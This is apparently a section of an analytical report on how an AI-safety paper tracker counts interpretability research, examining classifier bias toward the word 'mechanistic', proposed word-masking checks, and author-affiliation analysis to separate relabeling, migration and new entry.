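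If interpretability made up 28% of safety papers in 2023 and 2024, as it did over the whole period, the tracker found about 133 interpretability papers in those years. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 617 explainability papers across six editions of the same conferences, five of them from those years, and about 133 of the papers were primarily mechanistic. The comparison is rough and the exact match is a coincidence, but the tracker's category seems much closer in size to the mechanistic label than to explainability as a whole. The label may be influencing the classifier, or mechanistic papers may be more relevant to safety.

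A different definition would change which papers are counted. ETO, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that tracks AI research, ordinarily includes all explainability research in AI safety. Changing "explainable" to "mechanistic" in a paper would not affect a count that applied this definition consistently.

ETO's classifier was trained on labels produced by simple rules, some based on keywords and others on clues such as a paper's year of publication. If a rule treats recent papers as more likely to be about safety, the count will show growth even if the research has not changed.

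#### How accurate the sorting is

Language models can sort abstracts well when the categories are clear. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), three researchers checked a model's decisions about which papers were about biology by labeling 300 abstracts without seeing its answers. Their labels matched 95% of its "biology" labels and 89% of its "not biology" labels.

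Agreement can be lower when the criteria are more complicated. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compared models with human reviewers selecting papers for literature reviews. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one case, four researchers selected 8 papers from a sample, while at least one model selected 23.

The tracker's team adjusted the instructions until it judged the results fair by its own criteria, but it reports no error rate. Small errors could matter because the three classes outside safety contain 53,466 papers. If 1% of these belonged in safety, the safety total would rise by 535 papers, or 23%.

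Errors that stayed the same every year would affect the size of the count more than its growth. A classifier that responds to the word "mechanistic" is a bigger problem because authors have increasingly used the word.

### Hiding the word "mechanistic"

One way to look for such an effect is to hide the word, sort the papers again and compare the results. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) used this kind of check on labels that language models gave to short texts about people.

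Wang and Song gave three models texts containing the names of 995 public figures and asked for each person's occupation, age and country, based only on the text. In one text, the only information about Sheryl Crow was that she likes long walks and grows vegetables. The correct answer for occupation was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna answered "entertainment". It gave the famous person's real occupation in 17% of such texts, but never gave that occupation when an invented name replaced the real one. The other two models made no such errors.

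When the text stated a different occupation, all three models followed the text. If the same is true of abstracts, the word "mechanistic" would influence the classifier most when an abstract doesn't make clear whether the research concerns safety. The classifier might then rely on what it learned in training about the mechanistic community.

Replacing the names with a placeholder eliminated the errors about occupation, age and country. Wang and Song also compared each model's answers with and without the name and used the second answer whenever the two differed. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but required labeling every text twice.

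The tracker's team has published its code, instructions and results, so anyone could run a similar check:

1. Find every paper that uses "mechanistic" or a related term in its title or abstract.
2. Replace the terms with neutral wording and sort the papers again with the same model and instructions.
3. Sort the original versions a second time to see how many papers change class by chance.
4. Count the papers that leave the safety class in each year, beyond the number expected by chance.

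In an invented example, the language model first classifies 20 papers from an early year and 200 from a later year as interpretability. With the terms hidden, it classifies 18 and 120 that way. Measured growth falls from tenfold to 6.7-fold, so the model's sensitivity to the label had inflated it by a factor of 1.5.

The hardest choice is which terms to hide from the classifier. "Mechanistic" may accurately describe what a study did, and "circuit" and "activation patching" are even more likely to, so hiding these words could make the classifier miss relevant research. One option is to run the classifier twice, hiding only the field's name the first time and also hiding statements about safety the second time, with the names of methods left visible in both runs.

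Deleting words can also leave sentences that make little sense. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has a language model rewrite only the parts of a text that contain an unwanted clue. For instance, it would change the signs of gender in a biography used to predict someone's occupation. The same approach could turn "a mechanistic study of grammar" into "a study of grammar inside a language model".

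It could also add the mechanistic label to probing papers that the tracker put outside safety. If many then moved into the safety class, the original count had left out research for using an older name.

To improve text classifiers, *MASKER* (2020) trained them to reconstruct missing keywords from the surrounding text and not to be confident when most of the words other than the keywords were missing. The second method suggests another test for the tracker, in which the model would see little more than the suspect terms. If the model still put most of the papers in the same classes, those terms would be enough to produce the result, though they might not be the only cause.

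The tracker publishes the classifier's reasoning for each paper, and searching it for "mechanistic" would be an easy first step. But a model's stated reasons can be wrong. In the Sheryl Crow example, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that Crow "is identified as an entertainer", but that was not in the text.

Even a classifier that ignored the label "mechanistic interpretability" would count an old kind of study that had been given a new name, as long as the study was about model internals. To find out whether the research is new, one has to look at who wrote it.

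### Who wrote the safety papers

The tracker's third step looks for ties to safety organizations, training programs and funders. It covers all safety papers, not just those on interpretability.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers searched | 9 | 954 |
| With a tie to a tracked organization or funder | 5 (56%) | 150 (16%) |
| With no tie found | 4 (44%) | 804 (84%) |

The team concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. Of the 945 additional papers, 800 (85%) have no known tie to those organizations.

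The fall from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026 is less reliable than it looks because the 2019 figure comes from only nine papers. But the tracker found ties for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers across all years, so the share for 2019–2025 was about a third, twice the share in 2026.

The counts of ties are lower bounds because the search covers a fixed list of organizations and checks only each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgments. The team estimates that the search missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure from 150 to about 167, which hardly changes the conclusion. Organizations missing from the list, especially new ones, could matter more.

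The figures for interpretability alone could differ. MATS, the training program that brings newcomers into mechanistic interpretability, leads 48 of the tracker's papers, more than any other organization, so interpretability may have more ties than other safety research.

### Three readings of the same figures

Growth outside the safety organizations could equally come from established academics relabeling their work, from migration, or from entry. All three can also happen inside the safety organizations.

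| Reading | Example with a tie | Example without a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | A professor gets a safety grant for the probing research the group has done since 2018 and now calls it mechanistic | Another professor adopts the same name without a grant |
| Migration | A saliency-map researcher joins Anthropic to study circuits | A saliency-map researcher starts to study circuits at a university |
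| Entry | A former physicist writes a first interpretability paper at MATS | A new doctoral student writes one at a university |

Each paper adds one to the total whichever row it is in, and the tracker's figures show only its column. The sorting into columns is also imprecise. Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, is on the tracker's list and is credited with leading 46 papers, partly because the classifier's standard for crediting it was loose. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship across 200 safety papers, found that universities were the most central institutions and that a small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the network. Many of these researchers had moved between universities and companies.

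Authors' publication histories could distinguish the three readings. For each author of the 657 interpretability papers, a researcher would collect all earlier publications and note when the author first studied model internals, first used each method and first used the word "mechanistic". The order of these dates would show whether the author had changed methods or only the name for the work. Migration and entry can overlap, as with the physicist in the table, so the researcher would also need a rule for classifying people from other fields.

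*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) used a similar method for computer science as a whole and shows how easy it is to overcount newcomers. It took authors whose first paper on the preprint server arXiv was in computer science and appeared in 2024, and tried to match them to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. More than two-fifths of those it matched already had formal publications. A search for earlier interpretability research would therefore have to include NLP conferences, journals, workshops and blogs, or many established researchers would look new.

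In the study's comparison of about 174,000 first-time computer science authors, 91% had an established coauthor. Because the same paper can have both new and established authors, an analysis of author histories would have to classify people rather than papers, or report first and last authors separately.

The level of detail in the categories also affects the results. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared established researchers who moved away from ACL's conferences with those who stayed. With broad subject categories, both groups' later work looked almost identical to their earlier work, because about 74% of papers fell under "Artificial Intelligence". With narrower topics, the researchers who moved had changed subjects more than those who stayed. Broad categories could likewise make an interpretability researcher's move from saliency maps to circuits look like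 relabeling.

The same research suggests that the tracker's count may also grow because NLP groups change where they submit papers. The tracker covers no NLP conferences, so it can gain a paper when an NLP group sends its next interpretability paper to ICLR instead of ACL, even if the group is still doing the same research under the same name.
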